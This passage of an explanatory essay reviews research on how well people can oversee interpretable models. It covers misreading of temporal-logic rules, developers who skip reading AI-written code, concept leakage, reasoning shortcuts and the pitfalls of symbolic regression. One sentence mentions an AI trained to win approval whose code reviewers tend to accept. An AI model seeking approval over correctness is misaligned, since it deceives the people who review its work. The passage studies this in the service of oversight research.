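| Wrong when translating English into LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |

People read the logic much better than they wrote it, and the researchers did better than the students at both. But some of the reading errors would matter in practice. "The brake stays on until the car stops" is true in LTL only if the car eventually stops. Half of the 2021 students missed this requirement at least once, and an engineer who did the same would misjudge what the rule guarantees.

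These percentages probably overstate how often people misread a typical rule, because the team chose questions that students in an earlier class had gotten wrong. The tests also measured translation, and a person can translate a rule correctly without noticing what it fails to exclude.

### Does obeying the rule guarantee a win?

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this harder skill. They asked 62 adults to judge rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue robots win if they reach a flag and bring it home without being caught by the red robots, which stand still. A rule is valid if every plan that obeys it wins. The rules were in signal temporal logic, or STL, which adds measurements and time limits to "always" and "eventually". Here is a made-up rule in the same style, for a single blue robot:

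G[0,20](x < 5) ∧ F[0,20](x = 3 ∧ y = 7)

The rule requires the robot to stay to the left of column 5 at every step from 0 to 20, and to be on the square in column 3, row 7 at one or more of those steps. Suppose the flag is on that square and the red robots are all to the right of column 5. A robot that obeys the rule will be safe and will reach the flag. But the rule doesn't require it to go home, so it could pick up the flag and sit there for the rest of the game, which makes the rule invalid. A reader who pictures the robot taking the flag home has found a plan that obeys the rule and wins, and may stop looking before finding one that obeys the rule and doesn't win.

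Participants classified each rule as valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or invalid because it allowed blue to lose. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Half of the rules were valid, so someone who called every rule valid without reading it would score about 50%. The participants averaged 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

People were more likely to call a rule valid than invalid, even when it allowed blue to lose. Approving a rule that permits failure is more dangerous for oversight than rejecting a valid one. Siu and colleagues also presented some of the rules as indented English or as decision trees. People said they preferred the English, but neither format reliably improved their accuracy.

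Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques engineers use to specify and check systems. Participants who were more familiar with these methods tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was weak, at 0.28. The thirteen were also very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. The other 49 participants were slightly less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, but the difference was too small to be much use as a warning of mistakes.

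The same laboratory tried to improve these results with a teaching method. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) gave 55 people a simpler game, in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps while keeping its distance from the red players. The rules used the words "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols. The only possible answers were "valid" and "invalid", so guessing would be right half the time.

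One group just said whether a rule was valid. A second group had to draw three winning paths before calling a rule valid, or one losing path before calling it invalid. A third group did the same with software that rejected any path that broke the rule. Educators call this kind of exercise active learning.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
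| Draw paths with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups beat chance, with an overall accuracy of 65% ± 15%. The differences between them were not statistically significant, even though the people who drew paths spent about twice as long on the task. But with roughly 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real gain of five or even ten points. The figures also exclude eight people whom the researchers judged to have given up.

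The first study's 45% and the second's 65% can't be compared directly, because the second had fewer answers to choose from. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1, the results are about 0.18 and 0.30. The second study also used an easier game and easier notation.

Hurley and colleagues did not find the lean towards approval, as their participants were about as accurate on invalid rules as on valid ones. But the paths they drew help explain how people come to approve a bad rule. In the group without feedback, a third of the paths broke the rule they were supposed to obey. When a rule was invalid, though, people who got the answer wrong were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it. They had understood the rule well enough to find winning plans that obeyed it, and then concluded that every such plan would win. Finding winning paths could not prove this, because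 a single losing path that obeyed the rule would make it invalid.

The evidence suggests, though not uniformly, that people tend to approve what they can follow. Siu and colleagues found signs of this tendency when they reanalysed answers from Greenman and colleagues' study, and they cite work from the 1990s that found it among computer scientists reading Z, another specification language. The apartment results also suggest it, as does the case of the data scientist who thought the spike at 38 made sense. If the tendency is real, a reader's approval is weak evidence that a model is correct, whether the reader is a scientist rating a newly discovered equation or someone judging code from an AI trained to win approval.

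### Code that people don't read

People in all these experiments were asked to study a model, but at work they can skip the reading. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports a survey of 116 people who use AI to write software. Only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. More said they ran the code and checked the output (73%) or traced the logic mentally (66%), while 27% said they used unit tests, small programs that check whether a piece of code gives the right results.

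All but one of the 116 people surveyed had accepted AI-written code that was later found to contain a subtle bug. Those who said they read code more carefully reported that this happened less often (correlation −0.53), and they were much less likely to accept code because it "looks right". This is the most encouraging evidence so far that careful reading helps people catch bugs, but it relies on their descriptions of their own habits. Careful readers may also be more experienced or work on easier problems, and the survey can't separate these effects from the effect of careful reading.

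*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a programming course in which the AI assistant sometimes gave students code with a small, realistic bug that the researchers had planted. The students had to find and fix it. The aim was to teach them that reviewing code is part of using an AI to write it. The deployment covered 2,636 student sessions.

### Were the tests fair to readers?

Many of the participants were amateurs, and they had little reason to try hard. The apartment study paid a flat fee of at most $2.50, so nobody earned more by using a calculator. Siu and colleagues paid for correct answers, but accuracy was still low.

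Expertise seems to help, but the studies disagree about how much. Researchers misread fewer LTL formulas than students did. Familiarity with formal methods made only a modest difference in the first capture-the-flag study and no significant difference in the second, which included very few experts. According to Siu and colleagues, the earlier work on Z found that years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training did. None of these experiments tested the kind of reader Rudin has in mind, who knows both the notation and the subject well, such as a lung specialist who has worked with a risk model for months.

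The tasks were also short. In Hurley and colleagues' study, an extra twenty minutes improved accuracy only a little, but we can infer almost nothing from this about the effect of weeks of practice. The researchers point out that much of the evidence for active learning comes from courses that last a semester or more.

Few of the readers had tools to help them. The warning message in the apartment study eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula, but the software that checked paths in the robot game made no clear difference. A likely reason is that the warning identified cases where the model was probably wrong, while the path checker only showed whether a path obeyed the rule and didn't help people find one that obeyed the rule but still lost.

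Hurley and colleagues argue that the human scores matter even though a computer could have solved these robot puzzles by searching the grid, because winning the game stood in for goals that people can't state so precisely, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". Someone has to judge whether a rule captures a goal like that, and people who struggle with a small grid are unlikely to find traffic easier.

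A bigger problem is that these studies didn't compare readable models with neural networks. Neither robot study asked anyone to judge a network controlling the same robots. A person who is right about a rule 65% of the time may still be better off than one who is given a file of weights and can only watch the robot play. The apartment study did have a black box, but it was the same simple formula with its coefficients hidden, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would cope with the stranger mistakes a neural network might make.

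### Trying to break the model

The researchers themselves provide the clearest case of someone using the apartment formula to find a fault. They needed apartments that the model would badly misprice, so they read its coefficients and noticed that it added $350,000 per bathroom. They then invented a three-bathroom apartment to exploit this weakness. Many of the participants saw the same coefficient, but their task was to price apartments, and on average they hardly changed the model's answer.

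One participant in Hurley and colleagues' study judged a rule the way the researchers did, by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted to be caught. If the rule left the robot no way to get caught, the participant only had to check whether it could still fail to reach the goal in 30 steps. This method is sound because it looks for a losing path, and one is enough to show that the rule can fail.

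Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to search for such cases, or recruiting people who already do so for a living, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants. They also suggest that software could display varied paths that only just obey a rule, so that a person can judge whether they are acceptable. Their experiment tested none of these ideas.

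## Do the names in a symbolic model mean what they say?

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs hopeful names and then credited the programs with whatever the names suggested. For example, a researcher might call a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. According to the passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott thought this was "merely begging the question" and would mislead many people, especially the researcher who chose the name. He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, and then trying to convince someone that G0034 does any understanding.

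The people who priced apartments with a formula assumed that "bathrooms" meant the number of bathrooms, and they were right because someone had counted them. But a programmer can name a symbol UNDERSTAND without counting or measuring anything. The connection between a symbol and the thing its name suggests is called grounding. If the symbols in a formula lack grounding, a reader can follow every step without learning anything about the world.

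### Taking the labels away

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that interpretability depends entirely on grounding, and that symbolic models are no better grounded than neural networks. His example is a causal diagram. In it, the season affects how much it rains and how often people run their sprinklers. Rain and sprinklers both make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery.

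The diagram is shorthand for an equation:

P(a, b, c, d, e) = P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | a) × P(d | b, c) × P(e | d)

Here a is the season, b is rain, c is the sprinkler, d is a wet sidewalk and e is a slippery one. P(b | a) means the probability of b given a. Once someone fills in the probabilities, a computer can work out, for example, how likely it is that it rained if the sidewalk is slippery. But Wentworth points out that the same mathematics could describe his sleep, with the season affecting room temperature and exercise, both affecting how well he sleeps, and his sleep affecting how much he gets done the next day. If he replaced the labels with random strings, the model would behave exactly as before.

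He compares this with neural networks, where researchers would count it as a success to find a neuron that responds reliably to trees. The equivalent task for a diagram is to work out what each node stands for without seeing its label, and Wentworth thinks people are no better at that than at interpreting neurons. Labelling a node "tree" is no evidence of whether it tracks trees. He even sees an advantage in networks, because nobody looks at unlabelled neurons and imagines that they understand them.

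### Where the labels come from

Many readers of the post disagreed. One objection was that labels usually have a source. In an engineered system, the season might come from a calendar and the sprinkler reading from a sensor on the valve, so anyone who doubts the names can check the calendar and the valve.

This is a good defence of the models that Rudin recommends for tables of data. The asthma column in the pneumonia records did record asthma, so doctors could see that something was wrong with the rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying. If the rule had been about G0034 instead, they would have had no reason to object.

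The defence is weaker for quantities that a model learns. One commenter argued that the trouble with deep learning comes from the learning, and that a network would be readable too if engineers chose the meaning of every neuron in advance and set the weights to match. The answer in the thread was that people can't build models by hand for most of the tasks networks do. A symbolic model that matched a network on those tasks would have to learn its internal parts, and whoever named those parts would be guessing at what they represent.

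Another commenter imagined a program that detects trees by looking for green pixels. Anyone who reads it can predict that it will fail in autumn. By Wentworth's standard the program is not interpretable, because what it calls a tree isn't one. For oversight, though, the commenter has the better argument. The reader could predict the failure because "green pixels" accurately names what the program measures, even though "tree" does not.

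A second objection was that if a symbolic model can do a job with 5 unlabelled parameters and a network needs 5,000, people have far fewer meanings to work out for the symbolic model. The commenter added that having fewer parameters stops helping if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, since nobody could then read either model.

The third objection was that structure is useful even when the labels are doubtful. In the equation above, e depends on a only through d. Once someone knows d, learning a gives them no more information about e, whatever the letters stand for. One commenter argued that it would be great progress if researchers found a neural network running a standard algorithm on a huge causal diagram, even if they didn't yet know what the nodes meant. The commenter added that people who use a causal diagram directly have this knowledge from the start. The person who replied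 called this a decent argument and partly accepted it, but noted that a network is also a circuit in which each part is connected only to certain others.

These objections show that Wentworth's title is too strong, but they don't affect his main point that a label on a learned part needs checking. Researchers have since measured how often such labels are wrong.

### Concepts that carry extra information

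Much of this evidence comes from concept bottleneck models, which are neural networks designed to give their reasons in words. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines them as two functions, one after the other:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Suppose x is a photograph of a bird. The first function, g, is a network that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each concept in a list, such as "yellow beak" or "striped tail". The second function, f, predicts the species ŷ from those numbers alone. People label each training photograph with the concepts present in it, so the names start out connected to real features of the birds. A user can see which concepts led to the answer, correct one that is wrong, and see whether the answer changes.

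Two groups of researchers found in 2021 that the numbers can carry more than their names suggest, a problem known as leakage. Suppose that two species both have yellow beaks, and that g gives "yellow beak" a score of 0.90 for every bird of the first species and 0.95 for every bird of the second. Both scores mean yes, so the concept is right every time. But f can now identify the species from the second decimal place. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) states the general condition as

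I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity tells you about another. The left side is how much the predicted concept reveals about the answer, and the right side is how much the true concept reveals. For these two birds, the true concept can't tell them apart and the predicted one tells them apart perfectly.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that a high accuracy score for the concepts doesn't rule out leakage. The paper proposes a test that predicts the answer using only the concepts least related to it. If the predictions are more accurate with the model's values for those concepts than with the true values, the model's values must contain other information.

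Leakage also spoils corrections. A birdwatcher who sees a score of 0.90 for a beak that is plainly yellow might change it to 1. Since 1 is closer to 0.95 than to 0.90, f could switch to the wrong species. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round each score to yes or no before it is passed to f. This helps, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that a weaker form of leakage remains. A network could still encode a hint about the species in its answers to questions that the photograph doesn't settle, such as whether a bird has a striped tail when its tail is out of the frame.

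Some designs leak much more than others. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested this by retraining models after giving each image the concept labels of another image picked at random. The labels then carried no information about the image, so a model that relied on its concepts could do no better than chance, which is 10% accuracy with ten categories. One existing design, which predicts the category from unrounded concept scores, leaked strongly. The paper's new design showed no sign of leakage.

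A low leakage score doesn't always mean that a model uses its named concepts to produce the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more the predicted concepts revealed about the answer than the true ones did. In a single training run for each design, the basic concept bottleneck scored 0.05, two variants scored about 0.10 and 0.11, and a fourth design scored almost zero because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

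Designers have a reason to let extra information through, since a list of named concepts rarely includes everything that matters for the answer. In designs that let some information bypass the concepts, blocking the bypass can make predictions much worse.

### Right sums from the wrong digits

In a concept bottleneck model, people label the concepts. Labels are expensive, so many systems that combine networks with logic learn only from the final answers. The network picks out the concepts, fixed rules turn them into an answer, and training adjusts the network until the answers are right. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) review a problem they call reasoning shortcuts, where the network attaches the names to the wrong things even though the rules are correct and the answers accurate.

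An example from Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, is small enough to work through completely. A network looks at pictures of the handwritten digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 and decides which number each one is. An ordinary program then adds the numbers. The training data contains many pictures but only two sums, 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3, and nobody tells the network which digit is which. If it has to use each number for exactly one digit, there are eight ways to get every sum right:

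| How the network reads 0, 1, 2, 3 | Pictures of 0 and 3 | Pictures of 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 0, 2, 1, 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 3, 1, 2, 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 1, 0, 3, 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| 1, 3, 0, 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| 2, 0, 3, 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| 2, 3, 0, 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

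Only the first row is correct. A network that learned the second row has swapped 1 and 2, so the system will answer 4 when shown two pictures of a 1. A person who inspected the program would find nothing wrong, because the program adds correctly.

New sums would help, but more pictures of the same two sums would not. Adding 1 + 1 = 2 to the training data forces the network to read 1 correctly, and therefore 2 as well, which leaves only the first and third rows. Adding 0 + 0 = 0 then removes the third. No single extra sum of two of these digits eliminates all seven wrong rows.

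The same check works for any set of rules. Let g be the true concepts in a training example, β the rules, and α a way of mixing up the concepts. Training can't rule out α if

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g that appears in the training data. More varied data can therefore remove shortcuts, and for addition this is sufficient. Marconato and colleagues report that the full set of single-digit sums leaves no shortcuts, provided that the network reads each digit separately.

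Some rules allow shortcuts however varied the data is. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with the rule

stop ↔ (pedestrian ∨ red light)

which means that the car stops if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise doesn't. If the network swaps the two concepts, the car still stops in exactly the same situations, so not even a dataset with every combination of pedestrians and lights could expose the mistake. The only sign of trouble would be in the car's explanations, since it would report a red light whenever it stopped for a person.

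The swap becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network. Suppose an ambulance company adds a rule that lets the vehicle go through a red light in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the road. When a person steps out in front of the ambulance, the network outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian", so the ambulance keeps going. An engineer could even have a valid proof that the ambulance always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but because of the swap, the proof would only show that it stops at red lights.

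### How common are reasoning shortcuts?

Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that searches for every wrong assignment of names that a set of rules would accept. They ran it on eight standard test problems and tried to repair each problem by fixing the meaning of one symbol at a time until no wrong assignment was left.

| Problem | Symbols | Wrong assignments | Meanings fixed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
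| Four digit problems | 2 to 10 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Picture logic (Kandinsky) | 8 | 3,455 | 8 |
| Picture logic (CLE4EVR) | 8 | 5,759 | about 7, in the 80% of attempts that worked |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| Driving (SDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | no repair found |

The third column is based on the assumption that each name has exactly one meaning. The repairs did not rely on that assumption, so digit problems needed a repair even when the table showed no wrong assignments for them.

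In the first driving problem, the repair ended up specifying the meaning of all 21 symbols. The rules then gave no help in working out what the symbols meant, so the result was no better than having the engineers define every symbol themselves. The real problems may be somewhat easier, because the team used only two to eight invented examples for each of the picture and driving problems, and a full training set would rule out some of the wrong assignments.

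These figures count the mistakes a system could make. To find out what trained systems actually do, *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested four well-known methods on a digit problem with a restricted set of sums. The systems learned from the sums alone. On average, they identified between 3% and 13% of the digits correctly, while random guessing would get 10%.

So the shortcut was the normal outcome on this problem. But the problem comes from a collection built to study shortcuts, so it can't show how common they are elsewhere. Marconato and colleagues say it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications, partly because nobody can detect one from the accuracy of the answers.

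### Fixing the names

The most direct remedy is to give the network some labelled examples, and Andolfi and Giunchiglia found that one picture of each digit can be enough. Their network turns every picture into a point in space. The closer a new picture's point is to that of a labelled picture, the more probability the network gives to the labelled digit. Training then has to fit both the sums and these distances. The share of digits the systems identified correctly rose to between 95% and 98%.

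Accuracy depends heavily on how the network uses the labels. When the researchers first trained ordinary networks on the labelled pictures, plus more than 150 altered copies, and then ran the main training, accuracy reached only 33% to 64%, because nothing stopped the networks from drifting towards a shortcut after the first stage.

Remedies that need no labels did worse. One encourages the network to use all the digits equally often. Another requires it to redraw the picture from its own reading, so that it can't treat two different digits as the same. Neither fixed the problem alone. Redrawing can't detect swapped digits, because a network that consistently reads 1 as 2 and 2 as 1 can still redraw both. Labelling every 4 and 9 in the dataset didn't work alone either. Combining all three remedies fixed the problem in two of the three systems the researchers tested.

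Driving is much harder. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 dashcam images with all 21 concepts, the concepts' F1 score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed objects and false alarms. The method depends on the model representing pictures of the same thing similarly. That is easy for a handwritten 7, but a dashcam image can contain pedestrians, traffic lights and parked cars at once. According to Marconato and colleagues' table of remedies, none that researchers have tried on this driving problem prevents every shortcut.

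Sometimes people can change the rules instead. Marconato and colleagues suggest giving the car a rule that a red light and a green light are never on together. A network that called a pedestrian a red light would then break this rule whenever a pedestrian appeared beside a green light. This only works if the training data contains such scenes and someone thinks of the right rule to add. It also isn't possible for tasks with fixed rules, such as addition.

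If the shortcuts can't be removed, people can still find out which names to distrust. The *bears* method trains several networks on the same task and pushes them to use the concepts differently. If one network uses "red light" for pedestrians and another uses it for traffic lights, the task doesn't determine what the name means. If they all agree about "green light", that name is probably safer, although they could all have made the same mistake. Five to ten networks are enough in practice, and their disagreements show people which images to label first.

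All of this assumes that the rules are correct and fixed. Some systems also learn their rules, so many more combinations of wrong concepts and wrong rules can still produce right answers. Marconato and colleagues report that labelling the concepts is then not always enough, because the system can learn accurate concepts and still get the rules wrong. They also describe a similar problem that Stein and colleagues found in 2025 after asking language models to invent concepts and write programs that used them. Some of the symbols had little to do with their names, but the programs still scored well.

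### When can a reader trust a name?

A reader can trust a name when it belongs to a measurement that someone can test without relying on the model's final answers. For example, a driver can test the speed used in the stopping formula by checking the speedometer against a satellite navigation device. If a network estimates the gap to the car ahead, engineers can compare its estimates with a laser rangefinder's readings, in fog as well as sunshine.

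The test has to include cases where the possible meanings would lead to different labels. To check "pedestrian", engineers need pictures of people without red lights and pictures of red lights without people. They then have to check which label the network gives each picture, as well as whether the car stops.

They also need to check that the rest of the model uses the concept they tested. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a simple test that replaces the network's concept scores with the true values. If the final answers get worse, the model was relying on something other than what the names describe.

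No instrument measures "understanding", so that name is no more informative than G0034. The only variable in the battery equation from the first section is much clearer. It is a point on a curve, and anyone who has the cell's discharge records can measure it again. The equation also contains the number 0.0411, which has no name and is there because a search found that it fitted the data.

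## What does the search for an equation hide from the reader?

Unexplained numbers like the 0.0411 in the battery equation come from two nested searches. *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement, which most symbolic regression programs share. An outer loop proposes the form of an equation, such as a·v^b, without setting the constants. An inner loop then adjusts the constants until the error on the data stops falling. The lowest error it reaches, usually plus a penalty for length, becomes the form's score. The outer loop uses these scores to select which forms to develop further and which to drop.

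### Three ways to propose a form

Search programs differ mainly in the outer loop. A genetic search such as PySR's mutates a formula by changing one piece, for example a plus sign to a times sign, and crosses two formulas by swapping a branch of one with a branch of the other. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, points out that nobody knows how likely such a search is to miss a given good formula.

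A sparse-library search starts from a list of terms someone has chosen. It gives each term a coefficient and sets as many of them as it can to zero. Given the terms v, v², v³ and sin v, and clean data on stopping distances, it should return the coefficients 1, 1/14, 0 and 0. The best-known program of this kind is SINDy. *Complex Equation Learner* (Garmaev, Gauché and Fink, 2026) reports that SINDy works well when the true equation is a short sum of listed terms, and badly when an essential term is missing.

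A longer list of candidate functions can make the resulting equation less accurate. Makke and Chawla tried to recover simple polynomials from 20 data points. They got the exact answers with a list of nine powers of x, but only approximations after adding five more functions, including sine and the exponential.

In the newest kind of search, a language model writes the forms, drawing on the science in its training data.

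### A shorter rival to the stopping formula

Suppose the true law for stopping distances is d = v + v²/14, and someone runs a genetic search on recorded stops at speeds between 5 and 20 metres per second (18 to 72 km/h). The search returns a different formula:

d = 0.69 × v^1.42

| Speed (m/s) | True law (m) | Rival (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 17.1 | 18.1 |
| 15 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| 20 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
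| 30 | 94.3 | 86.4 |
| 40 | 154.3 | 129.9 |

Within the range of the data, the rival equation's predictions are never more than 1.3 metres from the true value. At 40 metres per second, twice the speed of the fastest recorded car, its prediction is 24 metres too low.

The search can pick the rival because it is shorter. The program isn't given the drivers' reaction time of exactly one second, so it has to write the law as a·v + b·v·v, which has nine symbols to the rival's five. Drivers, tyres and roads also vary, so suppose that real stopping distances scatter around the law with a standard deviation of 4 metres. The law's mean squared error is then 16, and the rival's is 16.83 if the speeds are evenly spread. With a penalty of 0.25 per symbol, the law's total is 18.25 and the rival's is 18.08, so the search picks the rival for its lower total.

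Without the scatter, the law's error would be zero, and anyone looking through the results would notice. With the scatter, the difference is only 5%.

The rival's victory is also fragile. Someone could write the same law as v·(a + b·v), which has seven symbols and makes identical predictions. That version beats the rival. But 0.69 and 1.42 aren't the best constants for the rival's form. With 0.57 and 1.48 it stays within about 60 centimetres of the law across the whole range, and it wins again:

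| Formula | Symbols | Mean squared error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a·v + b·v·v | 9 | 16.00 | 18.25 |
| 0.69 × v^1.42 | 5 | 16.83 | 18.08 |
| v·(a + b·v) | 7 | 16.00 | 17.75 |
| 0.57 × v^1.48 | 5 | 16.08 | 17.33 |

The rival formula that fits better is still 20 metres short at 40 metres per second. Desmond calls the usual definitions of complexity largely arbitrary, since some programs count symbols, others measure how deeply a formula is nested, and others measure how nonlinear it is. The usual ways of trading accuracy against complexity also lack a rigorous justification, and they can change which formula the program selects.

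Someone who sees only d = 0.69 × v^1.42 can't tell that it nearly tied with the law, that the search applied a penalty of 0.25, or that the data included no cars faster than 20 metres per second. But a careful reader still has some reasons to doubt the formula. Reaction distance grows with v and braking distance with v², so an exponent of 1.42 looks like a blend of the two. The units are also odd, because 0.69 must be in seconds to the power 1.42 divided by metres to the power 0.42. And at 1 metre per second the formula gives a distance of 0.69 metres, although a driver who takes a second to react travels a full metre before braking.

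Proof doesn't help here, because the rival also meets the guarantee from the first section that a faster car never gets a shorter distance.

### Good forms with bad scores

The table has two rows for the rival because a form's score depends on how well the inner loop fits it. The usual inner loop changes the constants slightly, keeps the changes that reduce the error, and stops when no small change helps. This works for a·v + b·v², whose error has only one low point. With a form such as sin(bx), the error has many low points that aren't the lowest, and the fitting can stop at one of them. If the true value of b is 5 and the fitting starts at 1, it can settle on a poor value and give the correct form a very bad score.

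Wang and colleagues built a more thorough fitter. It solves directly for the constants that only multiply or add, and for the others it tries eight starting points chosen to produce very different curves. The team then revisited the runs of a language-model search on 129 problems, and refitted each discarded form and the best form found up to that point. On average, 22% of the discarded forms then had the lower error of the two. The share was 6% in physics, 48% in materials science and 66% in the worst run.

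A lower error doesn't make a form correct, and a form with more constants may fit better for that reason alone. In a more convincing experiment, the team reran whole searches with the careful fitter and changed nothing else. PySR then recovered the exact form in 29% of the biology problems, up from 13%, and in 16% of the materials problems, up from 4%. In physics the rate rose only from 0% to 2%, so bad fitting was not the main obstacle there.

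Bad fitting persists partly because it is fast. In tests on 200 promising forms, the standard method took a median of 0.16 seconds per form and the careful one took 0.57, a difference that adds up over millions of forms. The person who reads the final equation can't tell when the search has discarded a better one because it used the faster method.

### Trying every short formula

To avoid missing good formulas, Desmond uses exhaustive symbolic regression, which generates every formula that a chosen set of symbols allows, up to a maximum length, and fits each one to the data. The computing time grows exponentially with this length. A full run up to 10 symbols takes about 200 hours of processor time, and searching much longer formulas isn't practical.

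In one test, the exhaustive search and five other programs received 100,000 noiseless points from an unknown curve. The exhaustive search returned

y = 0.3989 × 0.6065^(x²)

These constants are very close to 1/√(2π) and 1/√e, which would make the formula the standard bell curve of statistics. With the exact values put in, the error fell to zero within the computer's precision. A reader could recognise these numbers, but not 1.42. Of the five other programs, four found only approximations and one found the bell curve in a longer form. This was one easy problem, so it can't show how often genetic searches fail, but a reader could not have told from the four approximations that an exact answer existed.

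Desmond also replaces the arbitrary charge per symbol with a score called the description length. It is the amount of information needed to send someone the data with the help of the formula:

description length = misfit + k ln n + cost of the constants

Here k is the number of symbols in the formula, n is the number of different kinds of symbol, and the misfit measures how improbable the data would be if the formula were true. The misfit is summed over all the data, while the formula's length counts only once, so with enough recorded stops this score would rank the stopping law above its rival. If the score were instead the average error plus a fixed penalty of 0.25 per symbol, the rival would still rank above the nine-symbol stopping law, however many stops people recorded.

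Even with a complete search and a better-founded score, the accepted law may not come out on top. Desmond applied the method to the history of the universe's expansion, which cosmologists describe with the Friedmann equation:

H² = H₀² × (Ω_Λ + Ω_m × (1 + z)³)

H is the expansion rate, and z measures how much light has stretched on its way to Earth, so a larger z means an earlier time. The other symbols are constants for today's expansion rate and the amounts of dark energy and matter. Thirty-eight formulas scored better than this one on 32 measurements based on ageing galaxies, and 36 did on data from 1,590 supernovae. The best-scoring formula was H² = θ(1 + z)² on the galaxy data and H² = θ(1 + z)^(1 + z) on the supernova data, where θ is a fitted constant.

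The winning formulas are shorter than the Friedmann equation and behave almost exactly as it does over the limited range of the data, so Desmond doesn't conclude that the equation is wrong. This is the same problem as in the stopping-distance example, but with real measurements. The formulas diverge at large z, where (1 + z)³ grows much faster than (1 + z)².

In that case nobody can be sure which formula is true. In *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023) studied how the acceleration of stars and gas in galaxies depends on the visible matter. To test their search, they made artificial data from a known law, with the same range and measurement errors as the real data from 147 galaxies, and searched more than 22 million formulas. Fifteen of them scored better than the known law. The team concluded that more measurements of the same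 kind would not be enough to put the true law first. Astronomers would need more precise measurements or, better still, a wider range of accelerations.

A reader can be uncertain about an equation even when the search for it was careful and transparent. The exhaustive search was complete and anyone could repeat it, but the data were not enough to distinguish the true law from its rivals.

### Do experts agree with the scores?

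Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*, asked 23 volunteers, who all had doctorates or were studying for them, to compare equations that programs had found with the true ones. They rated each equation from 1 (completely different) to 5 (equivalent). Their ratings had almost no correlation with how well the equations fitted the data (0.005), but had a correlation of −0.416 with edit distance. Edit distance counts how many symbols one must insert, delete or rename to turn one formula into the other, so one would expect a negative correlation.

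The volunteers judged how closely formulas resembled the true equation, which they could see. A scientist deciding whether to trust a newly discovered formula has no true equation to compare it with. Still, the result confirms that a good fit is weak evidence that a formula has the right form.

The same study found that good scores can hide a more basic fault, the use of irrelevant data. The team added columns of random numbers to the data. Of the equations one program found that fitted almost perfectly, 45% used at least one of these columns. A reader who knows what the columns mean could notice this at once.

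The study also criticises older tests for drawing their data from narrow ranges. At everyday speeds, for example, Galileo's rule for converting measurements between moving observers gives almost the same results as Einstein's, so no score based on such data can distinguish them.

*Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition in which programs produced formulas for forecasting COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions and deaths in New York State. An infectious disease expert saw each formula with its accuracy and plots of its predictions, and rated how much she trusted it. The organisers found that comparing the formulas was hard even for her. She was the only judge, so the ratings don't show whether other experts would have agreed.

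Another part of the competition tested formulas outside the range of their data. The organisers gave the programs a curve for x between −15 and 15, then checked the formulas between 15 and 40. Most of the formulas did badly, often worse than one that always gave the average.

### Has the language model seen the answer before?

Many tests of symbolic regression use equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, which were probably in language models' training data. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026) warns that strong results on older tests may partly reflect memorisation. In *InsightSR* (2026), a search guided by a language model recovered 95% of the Feynman equations exactly.

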